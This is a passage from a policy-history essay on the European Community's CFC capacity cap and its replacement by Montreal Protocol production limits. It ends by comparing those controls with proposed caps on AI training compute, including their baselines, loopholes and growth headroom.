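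Countries with little or no CFC production capacity had the most to lose from a global cap. Canada's expert warned that it could transfer significant sums from developing countries to producers in rich ones. The Community replied that substitutes would compete with CFCs, so nobody's market share was guaranteed, and its revised text exempted developing countries' vital uses. The exemption addressed much of the objection but weakened the cap, because each country could decide which uses were vital.

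It is less certain that the cap would have favoured European producers over those in the Toronto Group. Canada had proportionally more idle plant than the Community, and Sweden and Norway made no CFCs. The outcome depended mainly on the United States, whose papers for UNEP's 1986 workshop covered past production and economic projections but not capacity. But the Community had a large advantage in tonnes. Its factories could have added almost 158,000 tonnes a year, more than it exported in 1984, compared with about 15,000 in Canada and 13,000 in Australia.

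Benedick (2005) was much harsher about the Community's motives. In testimony to the US Senate, he called it "the primary opponent of action" and said its position was largely self-serving. *Ozone Diplomacy*, the student essay, similarly links that position to European industry and to the views of Britain, France and Italy. Benedick had negotiated against the Community, and he describes it as a group of twelve countries, which fits the talks after January 1986 better than those of 1985, when it had ten. The terms of the proposal still support part of his criticism, because European producers would have accepted a cap they already had, set far above their output, and an aerosol cut they had completed in 1981.

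### What the aerosol options asked of their sponsors

The Community could make a similar complaint about the Toronto Group. The Community's expert said in January that the four options were still essentially a ban on CFCs in aerosols, and that the sponsors had made no effort to limit production. Most of the sponsors had restricted aerosols years earlier. Canadian companies used 15,300 tonnes of CFCs in aerosols in 1974 and only 7.2 per cent of that amount by 1982, so Canada had already gone well beyond an 80 per cent cut. Sweden used only about 150 tonnes in aerosols in 1984.

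The baseline helped these countries. The Toronto Group measured its cuts from each country's year of maximum use, which for Canada came before its ban. The American expert presented this as a merit, saying the format would "reward past action by Governments". Several sponsors would therefore have had little or nothing left to do, although countries that had acted early could fairly ask for credit.

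The Community would have had to do much more. Its aerosol sales in 1983 were 113,895 tonnes, 54 per cent of the total that western producers reported. To meet the 80 per cent option, it would have had to cut its 1984 aerosol use of CFC-11 and CFC-12 by a further 69 per cent. Even the option with a capacity cap would have required a further cut of 54 per cent. Cutting all uses by 20 per cent from the peak would probably have been easier. It would have required a reduction of about 19 per cent from the 1984 level, if the cut is measured from 1976 and CFC-113 and CFC-114 are counted as production minus exports.

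These figures explain why the Community resisted, but they are weaker as a justification. An American study presented to the working group had found that replacing CFCs in aerosols saved considerable money, and Dutch companies had already removed the gases from most of their cans. The additional cuts would have been large in tonnes but perhaps not very expensive for the Community as a whole.

The Toronto Group had no comparable answer to the criticism that growth in other uses would overtake its savings. Three of its four options allowed unlimited growth in foam, refrigeration and solvents, except that a country choosing the capacity cap could not build more plant of its own. The Commission pointed out that such a country could import CFCs instead. The Commission's own proposal did not restrict imports either, and in January its expert had called them irrelevant. These positions were more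 consistent than they look, because if every country had a cap, one country's imports would have to come out of another's limited capacity, whereas under the four options they could come from a country with no cap. But countries outside the treaty, and developing countries using the exemption, would have left a similar gap in the Community's plan.

The Toronto option that cut all uses would have been the strictest measure proposed if every country had adopted it. With 1976 as the peak year, it would have limited the western producers' sales to about 600,000 tonnes, compared with one million under the Commission's ceiling. However, a country that already had an aerosol ban could choose the ban option and let other uses grow. The Commission ended its paper by calling the Toronto plan a "multi-option to disaster", which was unfair to the option of cutting all uses but a reasonable warning about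 what would happen if each country picked the easiest option.

The European chemical manufacturers' federation supported the Community's position with model calculations by Guy Brasseur and Anne de Rudder of the Belgian Institute for Space Aeronomy. Brasseur and de Rudder found that a capacity cap would contain the threat if CFC use kept growing, and that an aerosol ban alone would not protect the ozone layer in the long term. The simple projection above supports the finding about an aerosol ban. But they used a one-dimensional model, the kind that British government scientists had criticised when American forecasts relied on it. Their finding about the cap also assumed sustained growth, so it did not address the complaint that the cap would do nothing in the near future.

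The two sides were therefore largely talking about different periods. The Toronto Group could show that its aerosol cuts would reduce emissions within a few years, and the Community could show that growth in other uses would later cancel that reduction. A treaty could have combined a deep aerosol cut with a cap on total production near the current level. One expert told the meeting that both approaches had shortcomings and that countries should reduce all CFC emissions, not only those from aerosols. Neither draft would have required every country to do that.

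### Vienna without controls

The working group could not settle the dispute. After Canada presented the four options, three other experts preferred them, one supported the Community's text, and four wanted to send both to the diplomatic conference. The group sent both as alternative versions of the same article and recommended informal talks before the conference to narrow the differences.

The draft protocol needed only nine ratifications to enter into force, so the Toronto Group might have gone ahead with a few allies, but it would have gained little. The Community made 46 per cent of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 that the main western producers reported in 1984. Without the Community, several sponsors would mostly have been promising each other to keep their existing rules. Some delegations were also in no hurry. Several experts had said in October that a protocol was not needed yet, and another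 wanted governments to adopt the convention first.

Negotiators also argued over whether the Community could join the convention in its own right, an issue unrelated to the merits of the cap. The United States insisted that at least one member state join as well, while the Community objected to making its participation depend on its members. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1984)549* (1984) describes a "serious confrontation" over this at the January 1984 session. The dispute was still unresolved a year later.

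The conference met in Vienna from 18 to 22 March 1985 and adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer without a protocol on CFCs. Parties accepted a general duty to protect people and the environment from changes in the ozone layer, and agreed to cooperate on research, observation and the exchange of information. They did not have to reduce aerosol use, freeze capacity or limit production. The Community signed on 22 March along with seven of its member states, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1985)644* (1985), and joined a resolution to continue work on a protocol. Six days later, the British minister William Waldegrave told Parliament that Britain expected to sign soon (Hansard, 1985).

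Britain then hosted the first meeting of the committee organising a workshop on ways to control CFCs. Daniel Gruffydd Jones, head of the British government's Central Directorate of Environmental Protection, welcomed the participants. According to UNEP's record, he said that nobody questioned the need for controls any longer, but views still differed on how best to achieve them.

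## From a cap on capacity to cuts in production, 1986 to 1991

The workshop on CFC controls met in two parts during 1986, and in December the Community offered treaty negotiators a limit on production in place of its capacity cap. By then European output was rising quickly. Producers made about 372,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1986, more than in any earlier year they had reported.

### Output in 1986 and the cap

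The 1986 figure comes from CEFIC, the European chemical manufacturers' federation, and a minister gave it to the British Parliament in 1988 (Hansard 1988). Utilisation was 78 per cent of the reference figure of 480,000 tonnes, so output could grow by 29 per cent before reaching the cap, down from 49 per cent in 1984. Output had grown by an average of 6.5 per cent a year since 1982. At that rate it would have reached the cap in about four more years (ln 1.29 ÷ ln 1.065), around 1990, whereas the Commission had suggested early in 1985 that this would happen in 2000.

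These percentages are right only if both figures cover the same plants, and they may not. Spain and Portugal joined the Community in January 1986. Portugal had banned production of the two gases, but Spain made them. UNEP noted that enlargement had brought in three more producers since the Council set the cap. The minister did not say whether CEFIC had counted Spanish output.

The sales figures suggest that it had. Sales inside the Community rose by less than 4 per cent between 1981 and 1984, then by 19 per cent over the next two years, to 259,000 tonnes. Adding Spanish and Portuguese buyers would explain part of the jump, although demand was also growing elsewhere.

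UNEP thought the Community could revise the reference figure to include the new producers. The Community probably never did, since the Council mentioned no amendment when it cited the two Decisions in 1988 and 1991. If the 1986 output includes Spain and the cap does not, the 78 per cent utilisation figure is too high. If, for illustration, Spanish plants made 20,000 tonnes, utilisation in the other member states would have been 73 per cent, growth since 1982 would have been about 5 per cent a year, and the cap would not have bound until about 1992.

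British industry estimated 1986 output of CFC-11, CFC-12, CFC-113 and CFC-114 at 440,000 tonnes (Hansard, 1987), almost exactly CEFIC's total for the same four gases. The two estimates may rest on the same company returns, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are accurate.

Despite these doubts, the cap was likely to restrict production much sooner than it had seemed in 1984, which supports the Commission's argument that it was a real limit.

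### What the workshops made of capacity caps

Before the first part of the workshop, held in Rome in May 1986, UNEP asked governments for data on production, capacity, use and trade. It sent more than 170 requests and received 18 replies. UNEP thought the countries that replied might account for 80 to 85 per cent of world production, but called this estimate speculative because it had no recent, reliable figures from eastern Europe, China or South Africa. A French participant asked how 18 replies could cover so much of the industry. This was possible largely because 21 companies already reported their production and sales through an American trade association, although those returns did not include capacity.

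They also disagreed about how fast production would grow. An American consultant, Michael Gibbs, used papers submitted by governments and companies to derive possible rates of 1.2, 2.5 and 3.8 per cent a year up to 2050. Industry and British participants objected that nobody could forecast demand so far ahead. According to UNEP's *Report of the First Part of the Workshop* (1986), delegates agreed only that modellers should choose rates between 0 and 5 per cent. If a producer started as far below its cap as the Community was in 1984, it would reach the cap in about eight years at 5 per cent growth and never at zero growth.

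Companies had little interest in building new plants in any case. John Mills of ICI, speaking for CEFIC, said that the environmental threat and the prospect of regulation would deter the industry from investing in more capacity. An American participant said that US industry knew of no plans to expand capacity for CFC-11 and CFC-12 in the United States, Europe or Japan. If they were right, a freeze on capacity in those places would not have blocked any planned expansion.

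The second part of the workshop, held in Leesburg, Virginia, in September, compared ways of controlling CFCs. UNEP's *Report of the Second Part of the Workshop* (1986) summarises three very different estimates of what a worldwide capacity cap would achieve.

Irving Mintzer of the World Resources Institute, an American research organisation, estimated that the atmosphere would contain 14 parts per billion of chlorine in 2075 if CFC production grew by 1 per cent a year without controls. Bans on particular uses would reduce this to between 12 and 14 if producers could sell the CFCs to other users. Capping production at existing capacity would reduce it to about 11, and holding production at the 1984 level would reduce it to 7. He concluded that neither the Community's cap nor a worldwide aerosol ban was adequate. By his figures, the cap would still remove about a fifth of the expected chlorine,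 compared with half if production were held at the 1984 level.

Stephen Seidel of the US Environmental Protection Agency expected ozone losses of 7 per cent by 2050 and 14 per cent by 2075 under a global version of the Community's cap. He assumed that fairness would require giving every country the Community's allowance of 1.77 kilograms per person a year. With about five billion people in the world, this would have permitted nearly 9 million tonnes a year, more than twelve times what the main western producers made in 1984. The Community had proposed freezing each country's existing capacity, so Seidel was testing a far looser rule.

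Guy Brasseur and Anne de Rudder, whose work the Commission presented, assumed a ceiling on CFC emissions of 1.5 times the 1984 level. They calculated that if emissions grew by 3 per cent a year until they reached that ceiling, ozone loss would peak at 4 per cent around 2070. This result depended on methane and carbon dioxide continuing to increase. If those gases stayed at their then-current levels, Brasseur and de Rudder expected a loss of 6 to 9 per cent by 2100, even with no growth in CFC emissions.

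David Pearce, an economist at University College London who also wrote for the Commission, defended the Community's cap. He argued that a worldwide production cap "at an appropriate level" would carry a low risk of damage and direct CFCs to their most valuable uses. He thought taxes on emissions would have to be punitively high, because buyers responded so little to price. Lothar Gündling, a German specialist in international law, found no legal obstacle to a global capacity cap. He recommended letting countries add capacity if they could not otherwise meet essential needs, and requiring members to control imports from countries without a cap.

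Neither argument helped much with the level of the cap. Several experts doubted that the Community's limit was reducing emissions. One argument was that European companies exported about a third of their output, so any fall in exports would leave production even further below capacity. Others replied that the Community kept its policy under review and could lower the cap if monitoring of the ozone layer seemed to justify it, though lowering it would have needed every government's agreement.

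Participants in the discussion also identified two ways a capacity freeze could backfire. American companies had voluntarily removed about 30 per cent of their capacity for the two gases in recent years, while European companies had removed none. A freeze at current levels would therefore have favoured companies that had kept idle plant. Talk of a future freeze also gave countries a reason to build factories immediately, in case they could not do so later.

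Japan's CFC producers and aerosol companies objected for a different reason. Writing on their behalf in *Economy of the reduction measures which have been proposed*, Kurosawa and Imazeki (1986) argued that under a capacity cap, producers would lose business and a large opportunity to make their plants cheaper to run. According to UNEP's summary, the savings would have come from new technology. A cap could prevent these savings even while it did not limit production, if it stopped a company from building a more efficient plant before closing the old one. Kurosawa and Imazeki preferred a limit on production or use per head, which they considered fairer.

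Ichiro Araki, of Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry, took almost the opposite view. He proposed capping capacity for CFC-11 and CFC-12 at existing levels for an initial period of perhaps five years. Governments would then decide whether they knew enough to set quotas for production or consumption. He worried that unlimited emissions might do severe damage while they waited.

James Hammitt of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared the cost of making moderate cuts immediately with the cost of waiting five to ten years and then making steeper cuts that would protect the ozone layer equally well. Acting immediately was cheaper if the chance that cuts would prove necessary was above roughly 30 to 50 per cent. Where plants had plenty of spare capacity, a provisional cap like Araki's counts as waiting in this comparison.

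Benedick, who chaired the meeting, warned governments against holding to positions that were "essentially painless with respect to their current situation". Both sides had held such positions in the deadlock of 1985.

### The Community's offer of December 1986

Negotiators met in Geneva on 1 December 1986 to start work on a protocol. The next day the Community circulated a paper, *Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1986). It proposed that, as a first stage, existing producers limit their production, possibly to the 1986 level. The Community described the proposal as a basis for discussion, "not a formal EC position".

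The Community still wanted to regulate supply. It argued that CFCs must be made before they can be emitted, that a limit on production would be easy to enforce, and that limits on use would need detailed trade data that did not exist. These points were equally true in 1985, when the Community used much the same reasoning to defend the capacity cap. Now it applied that reasoning to the amount companies actually produced.

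Holding output at 372,000 tonnes would have prevented the 108,000 tonnes of growth that the capacity cap still allowed.

The 1986 baseline still suited European producers, because output that year was 29 per cent higher than in 1982 by CEFIC's figures, though enlargement may account for some of the increase. A 1984 baseline would have given them about 50,000 tonnes less. But 1986 was nearly over, so companies had little time to raise production in the hope of a larger allowance.

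The European Community (1986) proposed model articles that showed how the idea might work as treaty law. Each country would multiply its output of each gas by a weight for the damage that gas did to ozone, add the results and keep the total within its limit. A developing country that made no CFCs could produce as much as it had consumed in 1986. Scientists would assess the evidence at least a year before each review, and governments could then adjust the limits, the weights and the list of gases. The Community scheduled no cuts and proposed only to study restrictions on trade with countries outside the treaty.

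The United States wanted much more. According to UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1986), its representative called for a freeze at or near current levels, followed by scheduled reductions of perhaps up to 95 per cent. The proposed limit applied to "adjusted production", meaning a country's output plus imports, minus exports and any CFCs it destroyed. This roughly measures a country's use, so the limit would also restrain countries that imported all their CFCs.

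Canada proposed a global limit on emissions, which countries would share according to national income and population, with income given three quarters of the weight. One expert from a developing country complained that this weighting discriminated against poor countries. Another delegate rejected production limits altogether and warned that freezing output at the 1986 level would give current producers a monopoly. The capacity cap had drawn a similar objection, which the Community's new proposal addressed only in part, through the allowance for developing countries.

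### What moved the Community

The European Commission completed its long-delayed review of CFC controls on 20 November 1986 and asked ministers for authority to take part in the negotiations. EU Monitor's *Authorization of the Commission to participate in the negotiations* (1986), an entry in a legislative database, lists a decision four days later. The Community therefore reconsidered its policy shortly before Geneva, but these dates do not show why it changed course.

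The Community itself gave a political explanation. It told the other negotiators that world opinion now favoured stricter overall controls, and that governments should find a practical first step because they could not agree on a safe level of emissions. It did not claim that scientists had shown the capacity cap to be inadequate.

The science had nevertheless become more worrying. UNEP reported that measurements now showed a statistically significant loss of ozone at an altitude of 40 kilometres, consistent with theory. At Leesburg, Ivar Isaksen of the University of Oslo presented results from a two-dimensional model, the kind that British scientists had found missing from the earlier American work. He calculated that growing emissions would cause marked ozone losses, worst at high latitudes in winter and spring. John Hoffman of the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that emissions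 would have to fall by 85 per cent just to keep the atmospheric concentration of CFCs at its current level.

The influence of the Antarctic ozone hole is harder to assess. It probably added to the sense of urgency, but the case for limiting production did not depend on it. UNEP's deputy director mentioned the hole when he opened the Geneva talks, and Argentina's representative spoke of the losses near the southern tip of his continent. But NASA's Robert Watson had advised delegates at Leesburg not to let the hole influence their approach to a protocol until scientists had studied it for another year or two, and the Community did not mention it in its discussion paper.

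Rising output undermined the old policy more directly. In 1983 the Community justified leaving its rules unchanged partly by citing forecasts that assumed constant emissions. But world production grew by about 7 per cent in both 1983 and 1984, and Community output also rose.

National governments showed fewer signs of changing their position before the protocol. Denmark had ordered an end to most CFC aerosols from January 1987. But when an MP asked in March 1987 how Britain would meet its obligations under the Vienna Convention, the government still pointed to the precautionary measures of 1980 (Hansard, 1987). Benedick reported that companies were asking governments for clearer signals about future limits. European producers could also see that a freeze at 1986 levels was much milder than the American plan. American pressure is therefore probably part of the explanation, particularly for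 the cuts that the Community accepted the following year.

### The Montreal Protocol and Regulation 3322/88

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. They agreed to freeze production and consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut both by 20 per cent and eventually by half. These cuts went further than the freeze the Community had suggested the previous December, but not as far as the near-elimination the United States had raised.

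The Community applied the protocol through *Council Regulation (EEC) No 3322/88* (1988), which took effect in January 1989. The table compares it with the earlier rules.

| | Decisions of 1980 and 1982 | Protocol as applied by Regulation 3322/88 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on supply | Production capacity of 480,000 tonnes a year | Each producer's output and Community sales held at 1986 levels from July 1989 |
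| Scheduled cuts | Aerosols only, by the end of 1981 | To 80% of 1986 levels from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998 |
| Gases | CFC-11 and CFC-12 | Five CFCs and three halons |
| Imports | No limit | Quotas based on 1986 imports; from 1990, a general ban on the gases from countries outside the protocol |
| Who must comply | Member states | Producers and importers directly |
| Data | Industry totals for the whole Community | Returns from each company every six months |

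Halons are bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers, and the Council froze their production separately, from 1992. Within each group, companies multiplied their tonnage by a number called the ozone-depleting potential. CFC-11, CFC-12 and CFC-114 counted as 1.0, CFC-113 as 0.8 and CFC-115 as 0.6. A company that made 100 tonnes each of CFC-11 and CFC-113 used 180 tonnes of its allowance. It could make 1.25 tonnes of CFC-113 for every tonne of CFC-11 it gave up, but it could no longer expand CFC-113 production without limit, which the 1980 Decision had allowed.

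The Council limited sales as well as production because the protocol covered consumption. In 1986 producers made 113,000 tonnes more than they sold inside the Community, and presumably exported most of the difference. Under a production limit alone, they could have diverted those exports to European buyers. The import quota limited supply from outside the Community. It started at 2,321 weighted tonnes a year, less than 1 per cent of Community output, and fell in step with the production limits.

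Companies kept some flexibility. A producer could sell another producer its right to supply the Community market. It could move production between plants in the same country after notifying the authorities, and between countries with official approval. It could also exceed its limit, with the Commission's permission, to meet the basic needs of developing countries.

After 1980, while ministers failed to agree on new measures, companies could raise production by using their spare capacity. Under the protocol, the limits would tighten on fixed dates, so a country that wanted to keep production high had to persuade others to change the rules. Governments would review the evidence and could reconsider the final cut.

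The Council also restored much of what it had removed from the Commission's proposal in 1979. Companies had to report their production, sales, trade and stocks, and the Commission could ask national authorities to investigate them. The Commission had to protect confidential information, but confidentiality no longer prevented it from seeing the figures. A new treaty article on the environment gave the Council a clearer power to legislate, though the Council still generally had to act unanimously. Because each member state could still generally veto legislation, the veto cannot by itself explain why the 1980 Decision was so much weaker.

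The preamble to the *Montreal Protocol* notes the precautionary measures that countries and regions had already taken. In the 1988 regulation, the Council was more critical of its own measures, describing the controls in the two Decisions as "of limited effect".

### The phase-out and the fate of the Decisions

Policy soon moved beyond the 50 per cent cut. By November 1988 Britain was calling for emissions to be cut by at least 85 per cent by the end of the century. In March 1989 the Community's environment ministers agreed to phase out CFCs by the same date. The parties to the protocol tightened its limits at their second meeting, and in March 1991 the Council of the European Communities adopted Regulation 594/91, which was stricter than the revised protocol in some respects.

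The regulation brought the halving of production forward by five and a half years, to January 1993. The table converts the regulation's limits into tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12. These tonnages are approximate because they are based on CEFIC's 1986 figure and the assumption that companies cut every gas in the same proportion. They exclude extra production for developing countries.

| Period | Permitted output, tonnes a year | Share of the 480,000-tonne cap |
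|---|---|---|
| July 1989 to June 1991 (Regulation 3322/88) | 372,000 | 78% |
| July 1991 to December 1992 | 248,000 | 52% |
| 1993 and 1994 | 186,000 | 39% |
| 1995 | 121,000 | 25% |
| January 1996 to June 1997 | 56,000 | 12% |
| From July 1997 | None, except for essential uses until the end of 1999 | 0% |

The second row is lower than 1986 output because the Council gave most producers one year's allowance for eighteen months. Producers in member states that had made less than 15,000 weighted tonnes in 1986 received eighteen months' allowance. The Council also set end dates for carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, two of the gases the Commission had identified in 1982 as adding to the damage from CFC-11 and CFC-12.

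The 1980 Decision had no expiry date, and the 1988 regulation did not explicitly repeal it or the 1982 Decision. In 1991 the Council called only the 1988 regulation superfluous and in need of repeal. It wrote, in the present tense, that the two Decisions "provide controls", so it evidently regarded them as still in force. A later law may have repealed them, so their formal status today is uncertain. In practice, the ban on production after June 1997 left the capacity freeze with almost nothing to restrict.

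## What the case implies for caps on AI computing power

The 1980 Decision capped factories' capacity to produce CFCs, while the Montreal Protocol later limited actual production. People who want to slow the development of artificial intelligence face a similar choice about computing power, or "compute". Developers train a large AI model by adjusting billions of numbers inside it until it performs well on its training data. They measure the compute used in a training run by counting floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. More training compute has generally produced more capable models, and training requires thousands of specialised chips that are hard to hide. Several authors have therefore proposed a compute cap, a legal limit on how much compute developers may use.

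### Caps and thresholds

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers advanced AI an extinction risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban large training runs, move most AI chips into monitored buildings and restrict research into better training methods. People could still use existing models (inference).

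*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed one worldwide cap at about the size of the original ChatGPT. Anthony Aguirre's later essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, last revised in March 2025) combines a much higher cap on training with a speed limit on inference. Its appendix, *Compute accounting technical details*, gives the figures.

A threshold differs from a cap because a developer that crosses it takes on extra duties but may continue. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, regulators presume that a general-purpose model above a certain size poses a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce the risks, but can still train and sell it. The AI company Anthropic proposed a similar rule for the United States in 2026, but its proposal would also let a government agency block an unsafe model, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's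 new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A US Senate bill, S. 2938, uses an amount of computing power to define the systems it covers, according to the legislative summary site Congress Docket.

| Proposal | Compute figure | Consequence of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP for a training run; 10^23 for further training of an existing model | Ban |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | Inspectors must approve and monitor the run |
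| Keep the Future Human | 10^27 FLOP for training; 10^20 FLOP a second for inference | Ban until an international agreement lifts it |
| Keep the Future Human | 10^25 FLOP | Registration |
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Safety and reporting duties |
| Anthropic's framework | 10^25 FLOP, plus AI revenue over $500 million or AI research spending over $1 billion a year | Outside testing, disclosure and a possible block |
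| S. 2938 | 10^26 operations | The bill applies |

Aguirre's cap is a thousand times higher than the other two, since each step in the exponent is a factor of ten. The EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold is also easy to mistake for a cap. Calling it a limit on AI training would be an error similar to UNEP's description of the capacity freeze as a limit on production.

The main proposals of autumn 2026 mostly avoided compute figures. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written rules. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* defines superintelligence by what a system can do, such as matching human performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill has little chance in the present Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen.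 Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

On 30 November two leading AI companies published their own proposals. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI suggested industry-wide limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for safety tests and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use a powerful new model to develop its successor. He still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

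None of these proposals appears to draw on the 1980 Decision, so the comparison that follows is new, and their authors have not endorsed it. The proposals draw mainly on arms control. The draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrows from the agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher and colleagues cite a 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and the 1922 naval treaty that made the great powers scrap dozens of warships. They mention the Montreal Protocol only as an example of a treaty that led Congress to change American law.

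### One training run, installed chips or total use

A cap on each training run resembles the Community's aerosol target, because it restricts one use of the chips and leaves the others free to grow. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a company with enough chips for 10^27 FLOP a year might train a thousand models just within the limit, or use its chips for inference. That is acceptable if only the largest models are dangerous, but less reassuring if many copies of a permitted model could do something dangerous together.

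Aguirre's speed limit on inference is meant to address that problem. Nvidia's H100, the usual yardstick for AI chips, can perform about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, so his limit of 10^20 FLOP a second equals roughly 101,000 H100s at full speed. Those chips would need about 116 days for a training run of 10^27 FLOP.

The proposal most like the 1980 freeze is a bill that Sanders introduced on 25 March 2026, which would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress regulates AI, according to PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Bill to Ban Data Centers*. The official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), lists a ban on building new AI data centres. Companies could keep using their existing ones.

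Such a freeze on data centres would probably hold back the AI industry as a whole, because demand for chips has been growing quickly. But it could still leave plenty of room for larger training runs, the ones that worry people most. A data centre's capacity is a rate, in operations per second, while training compute is a total, so a company can double a run's compute by letting it continue for twice as long. It can also move chips from inference to training. If its largest run had used a tenth of its chips, the company could train a model with ten times as much compute in the same time without adding hardware.

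The nearest equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's production limit would be a cap on the total computing a company or country does in a year. None of the proposals in the table includes one. Scher and Aguirre, at least, left it out deliberately, because it would also restrict the benefits of existing AI, which they want people to keep.

A third approach is to restrict the type of chip made. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* proposes that manufacturers stop making chips capable of training and produce only chips designed for inference on approved models. Owners would gradually retire their older chips. Training capacity would then shrink, whereas the 1980 Decision let producers keep every plant they had.

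### Baselines and the definition of capacity

The companies that the cap was supposed to restrain almost certainly supplied the Community's reference figure, and they had an interest in a high one. A cap written as a fixed number of FLOP avoids that problem because it doesn't depend on anyone's past use. However, a limit on installed chips would need a baseline, and even with a cap on training runs, inspectors need a count of chips to find violations.

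Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each country would have 120 days to declare every cluster of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. It would list their location, type and quantity, with serial numbers where available, and update the register at least every 90 days. A government planning a secret training run would be tempted to declare too little. If a cap instead froze capacity at its existing level, as in 1980, owners would gain by declaring too much. Inspectors therefore need to know whether to look for hidden chips or inflated figures.

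Regulators enforcing a cap on AI computing power would have far better evidence than the European Commission had. They could compare declarations with manufacturers' sales records and electricity use, and visit the sites. Under one proposal, a government would have to report any training run above 10^22 FLOP in advance, with the code, the data and an estimate of the total compute, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run. Aguirre would require whoever holds the hardware to report the computation it performs. Large clusters, starting at about 1,000 H100s, would also need regular permission from a remote controller to keep running. All this depends on governments agreeing to disclose what they know. In 1981 UNEP could not get CFC capacity figures from most governments, though those figures were much less sensitive than information about AI computing.

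Defining the capacity of a chip raises some of the same difficulties as defining that of a CFC plant. Manufacturers state a maximum speed for each chip, but chips in a training run fall short of it because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. Scher and colleagues assume that chips achieve half their maximum speed when they estimate the cost of training. One bill in the U.S. Congress defines a data centre by its "theoretical maximum computing capacity". This is a sensible test of who should register, because it is hard to manipulate. A cap based on it would be generous, because an owner whose chips achieve half their maximum speed could, on paper, double its computing without exceeding the cap.

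A chip's speed varies with the precision of its arithmetic, just as a plant's capacity varied with the ratio of CFC-11 to CFC-12 it produced. An H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Scher and colleagues would count either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer could not reduce its total by choosing a convenient number format.

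Their draft also covers any hardware that an owner could adapt for AI, whatever its current use. UNEP similarly wanted to count every production line "capable of producing" the gases, but the Council took a narrower approach in 1982. Under the draft, retired chips still count until inspectors certify their destruction, whereas the Council did not explain what happened to the capacity of a closed CFC line.

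### Inference, later training and small clusters

A compute cap would leave some kinds of computing unrestricted, just as the 1980 Decision left CFC-113 free to grow, and developers would have reason to move towards them. The largest gap in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is inference, the computation a trained model does to answer questions. Some recent models give better answers when they do more computation on each question, and a cap on training does not limit this. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the trend and warn that it could undermine their agreement if governments wait too long.

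Later training may be another gap. A developer can improve a finished model with much less compute than the original run needed, so Scher and colleagues set a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP for training models that already exist. The limit applies to each run, and their definitions do not cover several runs on the same model, so a company could try to divide the work into ten runs. Inspectors would probably notice, because they would have to approve each run above 10^22 FLOP, but they would need a rule that allowed them to refuse such runs.

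Aguirre's accounting is much broader. He counts the initial training, later training and the computation that produced the training data. Suppose a company spends 9 × 10^26 FLOP on a large model and then uses its output to train a smaller one with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Each run is below his cap of 10^27, but the smaller model's total is 1.1 × 10^27, so it would be illegal. But he leaves out discarded trial models, so a company could train several large models, keep the best and count only that one.

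The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would leave small clusters unmonitored, but this gap is modest for now. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach the banned level of 10^24. Owners could not legally connect several small clusters to share the work. Countries outside the agreement would be harder to deal with, as they were in the CFC talks. The coalition would rely on export controls and sanctions against them.

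### Headroom in years of growth

How much freedom a cap leaves depends on the growth rate as well as the headroom. In 1980 the Community's CFC producers had headroom of 62 per cent. By the formula used earlier for the capacity freeze, output growing by 3 per cent a year would have taken about 16 years to use it up. In 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing by a factor of four to five each year. At the higher rate, headroom of 62 per cent would last under four months.

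| Cap compared with the largest current run | 3% growth a year | Threefold growth a year | Fourfold | Fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.62 times as high | 16 years | 5.3 months | 4.2 months | 3.6 months |
| Twice as high | 23 years | 7.6 months | 6 months | 5.2 months |
| 10 times as high | 78 years | 2.1 years | 1.7 years | 1.4 years |
| 1,000 times as high | 234 years | 6.3 years | 5 years | 4.3 years |

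The last row covers the gap between the cap of 10^24 FLOP and Aguirre's 10^27. At these growth rates, that factor of a thousand amounts to between four and six years. A legislator comparing the two proposals would learn more from the number of years than from the factor.

The past growth rate may not continue, because money, electricity and the supply of chips limit training runs. But the conclusion does not depend on a fivefold increase. If compute grew by only 50 per cent a year, headroom of 62 per cent would still run out in just over 14 months.

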